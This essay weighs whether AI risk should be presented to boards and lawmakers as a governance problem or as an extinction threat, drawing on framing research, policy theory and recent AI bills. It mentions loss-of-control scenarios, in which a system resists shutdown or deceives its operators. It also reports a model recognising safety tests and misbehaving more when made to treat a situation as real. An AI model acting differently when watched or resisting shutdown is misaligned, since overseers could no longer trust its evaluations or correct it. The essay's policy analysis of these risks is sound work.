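# Presenting advanced AI as a governance problem or as an extinction threat: the arguments and the evidence

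## What is being reframed, and where the two vocabularies came from

People disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is, and also about how to talk about the danger. Even those who want company boards and governments to act disagree about the language to use. Some present AI as a powerful technology that, like aircraft and medicines, needs standards, testing, audits, liability rules and regulators. Others say outright that AI could escape human control or kill everyone. A third group considers those scenarios speculative and wants officials to address harms that people can already see, such as lost jobs or harm to children. Each group expects its language to affect who listens and what they do.

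The gap between the vocabularies is easiest to see where both describe humans losing control of an AI. In the 1991 film *Terminator 2*, the United States puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its strategic defences. Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires nuclear missiles at Russia so that Russia will fire back. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a compliance guide for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), has an appendix of four risks that every signatory must consider. One is "loss of control", defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking behaviour and resistance to changes in goals. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the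 code as voluntary and confirms that it is an adequate tool for companies that have to comply with the EU's AI Act.

Both the film and the code describe an off switch that fails. Skynet has a mind and a motive, but the code requires neither. The film follows the failure through to billions of deaths, while the entry in the code stops at the moment when people lose control and leaves open what comes next, though the appendix notes elsewhere that some risks may be impossible to reverse. In the film, a resistance army has to deal with the problem, whereas the code gives that job to the developer's own risk assessors, who report to a regulator, the EU's AI Office.

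### Rewording and re-emphasis

Scholars of communication call this kind of choice framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. A frame need not do all four. Entman's example is American news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned the rebels' aggression as atheistic, and implied that the natural remedy was to support the other side.

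"Framing" refers to two different things. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, people chose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22 percent did when the same programme was described as leaving 400 to die. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, calls this an equivalence frame because only the wording changes. An emphasis frame presents different facts. For example, a politician speaking about homeless families can emphasise children's right to safe housing or the cost of emergency shelters, and neither point follows from the other. In a review of political framing experiments by Brugman and a colleague, about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames.

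The difference between rewording an idea and changing the emphasis matters a good deal for AI. An official who writes "inability to shut down a model" where a screenwriter has a machine that will not be switched off has done little more than reword the idea, and a careful reader can get back from one to the other. An adviser who briefs a board on bias, reliability and liability but leaves out extinction has changed the emphasis, and the board can't recover the missing part from the briefing. Entman thought omissions of this sort could matter as much to an audience as what a text includes. Brugman notes that even a choice between logically equivalent phrasings gives listeners a clue to what the speaker thinks.

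Entman also warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on the reader, because people interpret a message through ideas they already hold. Many of those ideas about AI come from films. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them in technical subjects, and asked them to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots. Many thought first of the Terminator, and about a third used the title of a well-known work as shorthand, expecting the interviewer to fill in the rest. They mostly meant these references as illustrations, not predictions. The sample is small, young and educated, so it cannot show how a minister or a company director would respond. It does suggest that an audience may think of killer robots even when the speaker doesn't mention them.

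Researchers usually measure such effects with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different messages and compare their answers. A message can change what people believe about AI. It can also change the issue's salience, meaning how high people rank it among important problems, but beliefs may change without affecting salience.

### Words, outcomes and institutions

Reframing AI risk can change the words a speaker uses, the outcomes they mention, or the institution they ask to act. Much of the dispute over presentation comes from confusing these changes. A consultant who advises a client never to say "takeover" may still intend the briefing to cover extinction in drier terms, but a critic hears a proposal to leave it out. Someone who insists on the word "extinction" may be happy for a standards body to act.

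Changing the words does the least harm. Dropping an outcome is more serious because it can also remove a remedy. For example, an inspector whose brief covers biased or unreliable products has no reason to check whether a model resists being switched off. The outcomes most likely to be dropped are tail outcomes, which people judge unlikely but very large in effect.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that the way people understand an issue, its "policy image", helps determine which institutions decide it. Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a chapter on their theory, that insiders who portray an issue as dull or technical can keep it within a small circle of officials and specialist groups, where policy tends to change slowly and out of public view. If outsiders recast the issue as one of the big political questions of the day, other committees,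 courts and departments take it up, and policy can change abruptly. Baumgartner and Jones found that this had happened to the closed circles around tobacco, pesticides and nuclear power, among others.

On this account, technical language about AI gives people access to the bodies that write standards, but it may also confine the subject to those bodies. A warning about extinction bypasses the specialists and appeals to presidents and parliaments. Which is better depends on the goal. A closed group of specialists can do patient, detailed work that a parliament would never manage, but it is poorly placed to halt an industry. Involving more people does not guarantee the desired result either, since newcomers bring their own ideas about what the problem is.

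A speaker can also change only one of the three. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed catastrophic harms from models that did not yet exist, using an oversight board, mandatory safety tests and legal liability. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of the academic literature on extinction scenarios, calls the bill's framing alarmist. A lawyer who looked only at the instruments would probably call it ordinary technology regulation. Both descriptions are fair because the first concerns the outcomes and the second concerns the remedy.

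### From Erewhon to the extinction statement

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving faster than living things and would one day dominate people. He called for a war to the death against the machines, though it is unclear how seriously he meant it. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people had fought such a war and destroyed their advanced machines.

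Early computer scientists openly borrowed this idea from fiction. Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture when he told his audience to expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how this might happen. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, which he said was sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which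 a ship's computer kills most of its crew.

*The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels gave the idea its best-known form, but added consciousness, hostility and robot bodies, which Good's argument does not need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom left these out of *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. He argued that high intelligence can serve practically any goal, including a trivial one, and that most goals give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A machine without ill will might therefore disempower humanity because people stood in the way of its goal. Bostrom had earlier popularized the term existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Cinematic imagery persisted, however. Bareis and colleagues recall that Elon Musk compared work on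 AI to summoning a demon the same year the book appeared.

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and other machine-learning researchers, argued that AI accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, shut off its cameras so that it sees no mess, or experiment on an electrical socket while learning to mop. The same year, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong treated the off switch as an engineering problem too, publishing a mathematical analysis of when a learning system will not learn to prevent its operators from interrupting it. A system that earns reward for finishing its task, and none while it is off, may come to treat interruption as an obstacle, even without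 any intent to rebel.

The institutional half of the governance vocabulary took shape in 2018, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. It covered inequality, labour displacement, concentrated markets, strategic instability between states, and races in which developers sacrifice safety for speed. Research in this tradition often uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term leaves open whether any machine is superintelligent. Dafoe wrote the agenda at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The calmer language therefore came from people who took the danger seriously, some of whom had concluded that engineers and political scientists could do more with such language.

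By 2023 part of the field had returned to warning about extinction. ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and in March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had led the shift to examples such as cleaning robots seven years earlier.

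The organisers said openly that they wanted to change what people felt able to say. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said that concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult to voice, and that the short text was meant to overcome this. The forum post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* expressed the hope that the subject would become acceptable to debate. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave the Australian broadcaster ABC the simpler reason that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*.

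In Entman's terms the sentence is only a partial frame, because it defines a problem and ranks it but names no cause or remedy. A signatory could have had in mind a rogue system, an engineered virus or a war between states, and this breadth probably helped to collect the signatures. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests that AI is also a matter for governments and treaties, since few people would leave either to a product-safety office. The sentence links the most extreme outcome to the highest institutions in plain, formal language, which counts against the assumption that any warning of extinction is sensational.

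Officials soon used both vocabularies. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published ahead of an international summit that November, put "loss of control" between misuse and societal harms in a short list of risks to manage. Less than two years later, "loss of control" had its own entry in the European code.

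### Where the three positions part

As of December 2026, after a surge of public alarm in September, boards and legislatures are making decisions about advanced AI, and whoever briefs them has to choose between these vocabularies. More than a billion people use AI. The strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. At the leading companies, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, including research toward their own successors. Methods for keeping them to their developers' intentions, and for detecting when they depart from those intentions, are still imperfect.

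Advocates of the governance framing would draft a briefing around standards, tests, audits and liability, because they expect an audience that hears "takeover" to think of Skynet and stop listening. Advocates of direct warning reply that a briefing without extinction or loss of control omits the reason for urgency, and that officials who have never heard the worst case will choose remedies too weak for it. A third camp considers the worst case fictional. Bareis and colleagues, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers, found many bold claims with little support, and want attention to shift to how companies and states build and use AI today. People in this camp favour a present-harms framing, as do some who privately fear extinction but adopt it for tactical reasons.

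*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) instead divides the field into believers in existential risk, accelerationists who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and critical scholars of AI. These groups differ in how they assess the risk, but people who assess it the same way can still disagree about how to present it. For example, two advisers might agree that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe but disagree about whether to tell the minister.

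Those two advisers disagree largely about a question of fact, whether speakers who talk about extinction lose their audience's attention or trust. They also disagree about whether routine governance tools, such as risk registers, legal thresholds and company filings, keep people paying attention to unlikely but extreme outcomes once the dramatic language is dropped. Both may overrate language, and governments may respond mainly to events.

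The disagreement with the third camp goes deeper. Risk assessors usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. If the loss is everyone, even a small probability yields an enormous product, so the assessment depends almost entirely on whether anyone can estimate that probability meaningfully. Bareis and colleagues doubt that anyone can. They think nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They also report the critics' complaint that extinction scenarios draw money, expertise and regulators' time away from present problems. Advocates of direct warning dispute that this trade-off exists, and Hendrycks urged governments in his press release to deal with present and future risks together.

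## The case for presenting AI as a governance problem

Advisers who would keep the word "takeover" out of a minister's briefing have several reasons, which do not all support the same briefing. Some expect dramatic language to make a speaker less credible. Some think officials can act only on problems that fit their existing powers and budgets. A third reason is that governments already require other dangerous industries to show that their products are safe. A fourth is that people who disagree about extinction can still agree on audits, tests and incident reports.

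### Tone and credibility

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate of the credibility argument. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how well things could go with AI, and near the start he explains why he had said little about this before. One reason was to avoid what he called "sci-fi" baggage. People who discuss radical AI futures often bring in uploaded minds, space exploration and a cyberpunk mood, which he thought made others take the claims less seriously. He objected to the tone, not to the idea that such technologies were possible or likely. He thought it brought in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable, and that the result read like a fantasy for a narrow subculture.

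Those remarks concern AI's benefits, but Amodei applied the same thought to its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks a backlash was inevitable, and that it was already clear the issue would become culturally polarised and therefore gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, although in his view the danger was considerably closer than in 2023. He concludes that people should discuss the risks in a sober, factual way that can survive changes in political fashion.

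Amodei himself discusses the extreme outcomes. The essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and the title of its section on AI acting against people is a line from the murderous computer in *2001*. He lists several ways a model might come to exterminate humanity, including by concluding that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat every other player. He says he wants to jolt people awake, but he objects to treating doom as certain and to demanding measures that go beyond the evidence. An adviser can therefore cite him to support describing extinction soberly, as an uncertain possibility, but not to support leaving it out.

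The weak point in Amodei's argument is the claim that the language of 2023 produced the backlash. He offers no evidence for it, and later in the essay he explains the lack of regulation differently, saying that even the simplest restraints struggle to pass because AI promises trillions of dollars a year. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank on extreme risks, suggests political reasons why the "AI Safety Summit" held in Britain in 2023 had become an "AI Action Summit" in Paris by 2025. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* cites changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. In the United States, the second Trump administration set out from the start to remove regulation that might slow the country in a race with China, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. An administration with that aim would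 probably have done much the same even if every warning in 2023 had been sober.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked much of Amodei's essay but objected that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur and places himself in a false middle ground. The objection has some force, because Amodei defines the word to cover both a belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious style of thinking, and a person can hold a very pessimistic view and express it dryly. Amodei also runs a company that stricter rules would constrain. These points don't show that science-fiction language is harmless. Researchers can test directly whether it loses an audience, but Amodei only states the hypothesis in his essays.

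### A problem that officials can act on

A minister who fully accepts a warning about AI still has to act on it through mandates, budgets and committees. Most legislators have very little help in turning a warning into a bill. Leticia García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that warns lawmakers about extinction, and so is not trying to soften the message. A proposal that already names a regulator, a duty and a cost saves these offices work they don't have the staff to do.

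The American political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known account of why governments take up some issues and leave others. He published it in 1984, after studying health and transport policy in the US federal government. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, summarise it as three "streams" that run more or less independently:

- **Problems.** Only a tiny fraction of the things that could worry policymakers get their attention. Attention may follow a disaster or other striking event, and it soon moves elsewhere.
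- **Policies.** Workable proposals take a long time to develop. Specialists circulate them, amend them and gradually get used to them, a process Kingdon called "softening".
- **Politics.** Policymakers need a motive and an opportunity to act. These depend on their own beliefs, the national mood, interest groups and parties, and often on a change of government.

Policy changes markedly only when all three come together, during a brief "window of opportunity". Kingdon called the people who try to bring this about "policy entrepreneurs". They usually have the solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to, because a good proposal takes longer to prepare than attention lasts.

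Recent AI policy fits this description fairly well. After ChatGPT appeared, organisations worried about the most advanced systems saw a policy window opening. By the end of 2024 Anton Leicht (2024), who writes on AI politics, judged that the window had been too small for their ambitions, citing the failure of California's SB 1047 among other evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), announced a new window in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He endorsed four California bills that other people had written and that the legislature had already passed, which were waiting for the governor's signature. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane said it changed its mind because of a recent jump in what AI could do.

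Kingdon's theory also explains why the choice of frame matters to officials. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) takes the example of AIDS from the literature. More information can show how AIDS spreads, but it can't settle whether AIDS is a health, educational, political or moral issue. The paper's other example is access to transport for disabled people. A government that regards this as a transport problem can buy some special vans, but one that regards it as a civil right has to refit its buses and subways. Perry and Uuk add that a condition becomes a policy problem only if the public finds it intolerable, the government can do something about it, and people accept it as the government's business. A warning that humanity may lose control of its machines could easily make the risk seem intolerable without showing that the government can do anything about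 it.

This supports putting the proposal in administrative form. It gives much less support to softening the description of the danger, because Kingdon treats problems and proposals as separate things that different people produce at different times. A frightening problem can have a dull remedy, as with nuclear inspections. However, according to Cairney and Jones, policymakers may turn to a problem partly because they sense that a well-thought-out solution already exists. An extinction warning with no proposal is therefore at a disadvantage.

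It is unclear how far Kingdon's multiple streams theory can be relied on. Cairney and Jones examined 41 applications that one of its leading scholars had chosen as illustrations, and found that few were theoretically sophisticated. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found that only 334 of the 3,459 articles citing Kingdon's work on the subject from 2014 to 2022 applied the framework. The theory is good at describing how a law came about but poor at predicting the next one. Policy can also change abruptly, as Baumgartner and Jones described, without the slow softening up that Kingdon described.

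Advocates also can't count on a disaster to produce a wave of public concern about AI. Leicht points out in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that AI's role in a disaster may not be obvious. Investigators might establish that AI contributed to an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack only after politicians had moved on. This seems to me the best practical reason to adopt incident-reporting rules early, since without them officials may miss the event that advocates expected to persuade them.

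### The comparison with aircraft, bridges and medicines

The third argument appeals to consistency. García Martínez sets it out for lawmakers in roughly this form:

1. Advanced AI is comparable to other high-risk products, such as aircraft, bridges and medicines.
2. The makers of those products must meet strict standards and show that they are safe before the public uses them.
3. Therefore the developers of advanced AI should have to do the same.

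Familiar examples illustrate the second premise. Engineers have to prove that a bridge can carry several times its maximum expected load. A drug company runs trials in several phases before a regulator considers approval. An aircraft manufacturer stress-tests components, and an aviation authority certifies the plane before it carries passengers.

García Martínez notes that an opponent can attack the second premise by calling the existing standards excessive. Amodei gives examples an opponent could use in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he says that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. But few people would conclude that aircraft need no certification at all, so this objection mostly affects how strict the rules for AI should be.

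The first premise is more vulnerable. A bridge has one purpose and a known maximum load, whereas people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never listed, so nobody can write down the full range of conditions it must withstand. Engineers also understand why a bridge stands up, while developers train AI models instead of designing them line by line and cannot fully explain how they work. This second difference is less damaging than it looks, because regulators already handle a similar problem with drugs. They approve drugs on the results of trials, sometimes when nobody fully understands how the drug works, and then monitor for side effects.

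Medicine is no guide to handling a product that behaves differently when it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, recognised some of its pre-release safety evaluations as tests. When Anthropic's researchers changed the internals of a test model so that it treated the situation as real, it misbehaved more. A bridge carries the same load whether or not anyone is inspecting it, but if a model behaves well partly because it is being tested, passing the test is weaker evidence that it is safe. Amodei accepts that this makes all pre-release testing much more uncertain.

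Another difference is that an AI system can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. An aircraft can do passengers little harm before it enters service, which is why certification protects them. Lehane wants companies to notify the victims promptly when a model breaks through another organisation's security during development or evaluation. He also says OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before it deploys a model widely among its own staff. A rule that applied only at public release would cover neither these breaches nor internal deployment.

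*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and the balance of power, accepts that policymakers often borrow established frameworks successfully. But it argues that risk-based rules work poorly for systems that evolve unpredictably, and that rules built on individual rights do not address how AI reorganises decisions across society. The European Union has tried to combine the two approaches in its AI Act, which began as a product-safety law before the European Parliament insisted on adding fundamental rights. The paper proposes that the law treat AI as an emerging participant in society. Regulators can account for how AI differs from earlier technologies without going that far, for example by testing systems before internal use and monitoring them after release.

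These differences don't refute the principle that whoever creates a serious danger should have to show it is under control, but they do undermine the assumption that developers of advanced AI know how to show this. Applied strictly, the comparison to aircraft would therefore bar developers from releasing a product if they cannot demonstrate that it is safe, which is a stricter policy than many people who use the comparison would accept. ControlAI is comfortable with demands of that kind. Amodei, who knows the limits of the tests, prefers to begin with laws that make companies disclose what they test and what they find.

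### Measures that do not depend on the odds of extinction

The robustness argument avoids the dispute over probabilities. Suppose a measure costs *c* and prevents ordinary losses, such as fraud and security breaches, worth *b*. Suppose it also lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *d*, and the catastrophe would cost *L*. On a simple expected-value calculation, the measure is worth adopting if

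*b* + *dL* > *c*.

Someone who considers the catastrophe impossible sets *d* at zero and asks only whether a measure's everyday benefits, *b*, exceed its cost, *c*. If they do, that person and someone who fears extinction can vote for the same measure. But a halt to AI development has an enormous cost and comparatively small everyday benefits, so whether to support one depends almost entirely on *dL*, which the two disagree about.

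Incident reporting is a good candidate for agreement because companies learn from each other's failures and officials learn whether the alarming predictions are coming true. Amodei points out that an honest search for evidence of danger could also find evidence of its absence. Whittlestone argues similarly for crisis preparedness, because AI could soon make attacks on critical infrastructure more frequent and severe, and a government that prepares for them will also be better at spotting early signs of something worse. Whittlestone insists that such proposals must genuinely serve the other goal, and warns against introducing safety measures under false pretences.

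*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) bases its strategy on this idea. It proposes avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to regulate, and it argues that some measures can reduce risk with no meaningful effect on innovation. The main reason to start early is that institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the uncertainty clears may have too little time left. Optimists about AI can accept this argument as readily as pessimists, just as people who disagree about the chance of a fire can agree to pay for a fire brigade.

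However, people who agree on a measure may disagree about what it should contain. Someone worried about discrimination wants an auditor to compare how a system treats different groups of people, while someone worried about loss of control wants the auditor to find out whether the model conceals its behaviour from testers. Both will support a bill that requires audits, but they will disagree about which test to run if the auditor has the budget for only one. The calculation above also assumes that a measure never makes a catastrophe more likely. An undemanding audit might, if it reassured people who would otherwise have been careful.

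California shows how far this kind of agreement can reach. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, a much narrower bill that relied mainly on transparency. It passed its first state Senate vote 37 to 0 and became law in 2025. Its duties include annual updates to a developer's safety framework and quarterly summaries to regulators, according to Brookings, an American think tank. Both bills concerned catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, but SB 53 imposed lighter obligations, which suggests that opponents had objected to the obligations more than the subject.

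### Mild remedies and the wrong problem

One objection to the governance framing is that it suggests existing tools are enough. An official who hears about audits and standards may reasonably assume that somebody already knows how to audit an AI system and what standard it should meet. Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute describes California's approach in 2025 as "governance through transparency rather than outright restrictions", and a lawmaker could easily take that as a complete solution.

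Amodei regards disclosure as a first step. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be necessary, once there is clearer evidence of concrete danger. But much of that evidence would have to come from tests, and he has explained why a dangerous model might pass them. A policy of waiting for evidence therefore needs other ways to detect danger, such as monitoring models in ordinary use or examining their internal workings, and Amodei recommends both.

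Defenders of the governance framing reply that its language can cover extreme outcomes if writers include them. The European code does this in its entry on loss of control, and Lehane's article goes further. Alongside independent assessments, auditor standards and incident reports, it discusses fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion". Lehane says this is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. The article calls for common ways to measure progress towards it and shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

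So the reply is correct about the vocabulary, but officials need more than a mention of an outcome. They also need to know what observation would trigger action and who would have the power to take it. Lehane's article gives no threshold for stopping and does not say who would decide. It also never uses the word "extinction", so a reader could agree to every item without learning why a company would consider halting its most valuable work. Advocates of direct warning would say that this withholds the real worry.

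The other objection is that the framing may draw attention to the wrong problem. A legislature persuaded to act on AI governance may pass a law on chatbots or deepfakes, because most of what legislatures do under that heading has nothing to do with losing control of advanced systems. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in American states that year and called the safety bills a very small subset.

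However, safety legislation had more effect than its small share of that count would suggest. MultiState had expected broad consumer-protection bills to dominate 2025, but those bills stalled, and Colorado postponed the one it had already passed. Meanwhile, the supposedly defeated safety bill came back.

Some people would welcome the shift in attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that policymakers tend to dismiss existential concerns as speculative, and that for now they should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It says work on the misbehaviour of present systems should provide clues to the larger danger. This ordering depended on having plenty of time, and in July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. Fourteen months later Lehane reported that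 agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. That removes the main reason for putting off work on the larger danger, though there is still a case for starting with present misbehaviour.

Perry and Uuk suggest a more tactical reason to begin with nearer-term problems, because people who work on them gain contacts and standing that they can later use to bring up existential risk. This may work for a patient adviser who does eventually bring it up, but it also gives that adviser a reason to keep putting it off, since bringing it up could damage their standing.

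### What boards need and what lawmakers need

A company board and a legislature can do different things, though much advice on presentation treats "decision-makers" as a single audience. Directors can delay a product, pay for an outside test or refuse a supplier without waiting for public opinion or an election. The case for presenting AI to them as a governance problem is strong and simple, because it fits decisions they can already make. The board of a company that buys AI systems can ask for test results and incident histories, as it would for any other critical equipment, and a developer's board can decide which findings would stop a release.

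However, a briefing confined to the company's interests would treat an accident that kills everyone as no greater a liability than one that bankrupts the firm, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. A director will consider the deaths only if someone presents them as a harm to the public. A board also has power only over its own company. It can stop any of the company's systems that pose unacceptable risks, as a parliamentarian whom García Martínez met was confident it would ("That is what boards are for!"), but competitors may carry on. Amodei observes that the worst companies can endanger everyone however careful the best are, and that commercial competition makes care harder to sustain.

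Legislation can bind a company's competitors too, so it needs more justification than a voluntary measure. Amodei calls voluntary measures by companies an easy choice, but he wants legislation to be as simple and limited as possible because it imposes burdens on people who do not believe in the danger and might turn out to be right. The robustness argument matters more for legislation than for company policy, because a bill needs votes from people with very different views of the risk. Timing also matters more. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised anyone who wanted American legislation to prepare for the period just after the November 2026 midterm elections, before the next primaries ended the opportunity.

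In his article, Lehane asks different things of companies and Congress. He asks companies to monitor their models, including those in internal use, and to disclose serious incidents, and OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot make safe enough. He asks Congress to require testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports from the few laboratories at the frontier, and to establish measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Elsewhere, he says governments in general should agree on standards for halting that progress, but he does not include this in his requests to Congress. A member of Congress who read only those requests would not learn what should happen if the measurements were bad.

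## The case for naming extinction and loss of control outright

Advocates of direct warning worry that legislators may know AI developers should report incidents without knowing why a developer might have to stop work. The best known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked for years on the technical problem of controlling very capable AI before turning to policy and communications. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states their view of superintelligence. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Since the end of 2024, ControlAI has campaigned solely for an international ban on superintelligence.

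In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares tells his own side that he thinks many people who understand the danger, especially in Washington, are too cowardly in what they tell officials. He is criticizing the content of their message, and he concedes that an arrogant tone can provoke a backlash. He and his allies base their case on proportion, trust, common knowledge and confidence.

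All four arguments depend on how audiences react, and each camp has a motive to find its own message effective. The blog Astral Codex Ten noted in a review of the book that both sides say what they believe and also think it is better publicity.

### A remedy in proportion to the danger

ControlAI's plan for stopping artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, accepts that a ban would slow general-purpose AI, sacrifice economic and military advantages, and require costly inducements or penalties for countries that refused to join. The case for a ban therefore rests almost entirely on *dL*, the catastrophe term in the expected-value calculation given earlier. An official who has heard only about biased software and service outages has no reason to think that term is large, so a treaty to halt AI will seem disproportionate.

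Miotti and his co-authors add that officials will face pressure at every stage to settle for half-measures. They think that only the belief that human survival is at stake can outweigh this pressure, and that a vague dislike of AI may even do harm. They cite the environmental movement as a warning, because it has enormous public attention but welcomes anyone with warm feelings about nature. As a result, they argue, it often opposes nuclear power and other measures that would help with climate change.

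Soares tests the argument on SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for strong regulation. They did not, and he noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance kept objecting to AI regulation in general because they said it would help China or protect established companies from new competitors. Soares concluded that they saw AI as an ordinary young industry. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

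SB 53, the narrower bill, later passed, which supports the friend's view if the aim was to pass something. But Soares would ask whether a transparency law can prevent the outcome he fears. The proportion argument is therefore strong for anyone who wants a ban and much weaker for anyone who wants incident reports. Soares's reply to the second group is that someone who expects everyone to die and asks for annual paperwork looks "fishy". But an adviser can explain a modest request, as Amodei does when he says that disclosure should come first because the evidence is still uncertain.

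Even an official who fully understands the danger may not support a ban. A critic in the discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that ControlAI treats the problem as a mistake when it is a conflict of interests. Miotti and his co-authors say that interests coincide because almost nobody wants to die. But interests coincide only among people who already think the danger is high, and even they may fear a rival more. Soares recalls that an interviewer asked Vance, who had read the scenario *AI 2027*, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real issue, but Vance's answer suggests that the next obstacle is doubt about whether China would pause, which describing extinction will not remove by itself.

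### When officials find out what a speaker left out

Soares makes the trust argument in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book. He considers people who fear superintelligence but talk instead about job losses, chatbots that help terrorists, or the water that data centres use. He expects their arguments to sound slightly off, for the same reasons they privately consider these problems secondary. He thinks listeners will conclude that the speakers are either confused or not being candid, and won't want them as allies in either case.

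An official usually can't check an adviser's technical claims, so has to rely on the adviser's judgement. If the official learns that the adviser chose a topic for its effect, every other claim becomes suspect, including the true ones. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, adds that an adviser who changes the message to please one party will lose that party's trust once the inconsistency becomes obvious. She recommends using only arguments that a lawmaker could repeat to anyone.

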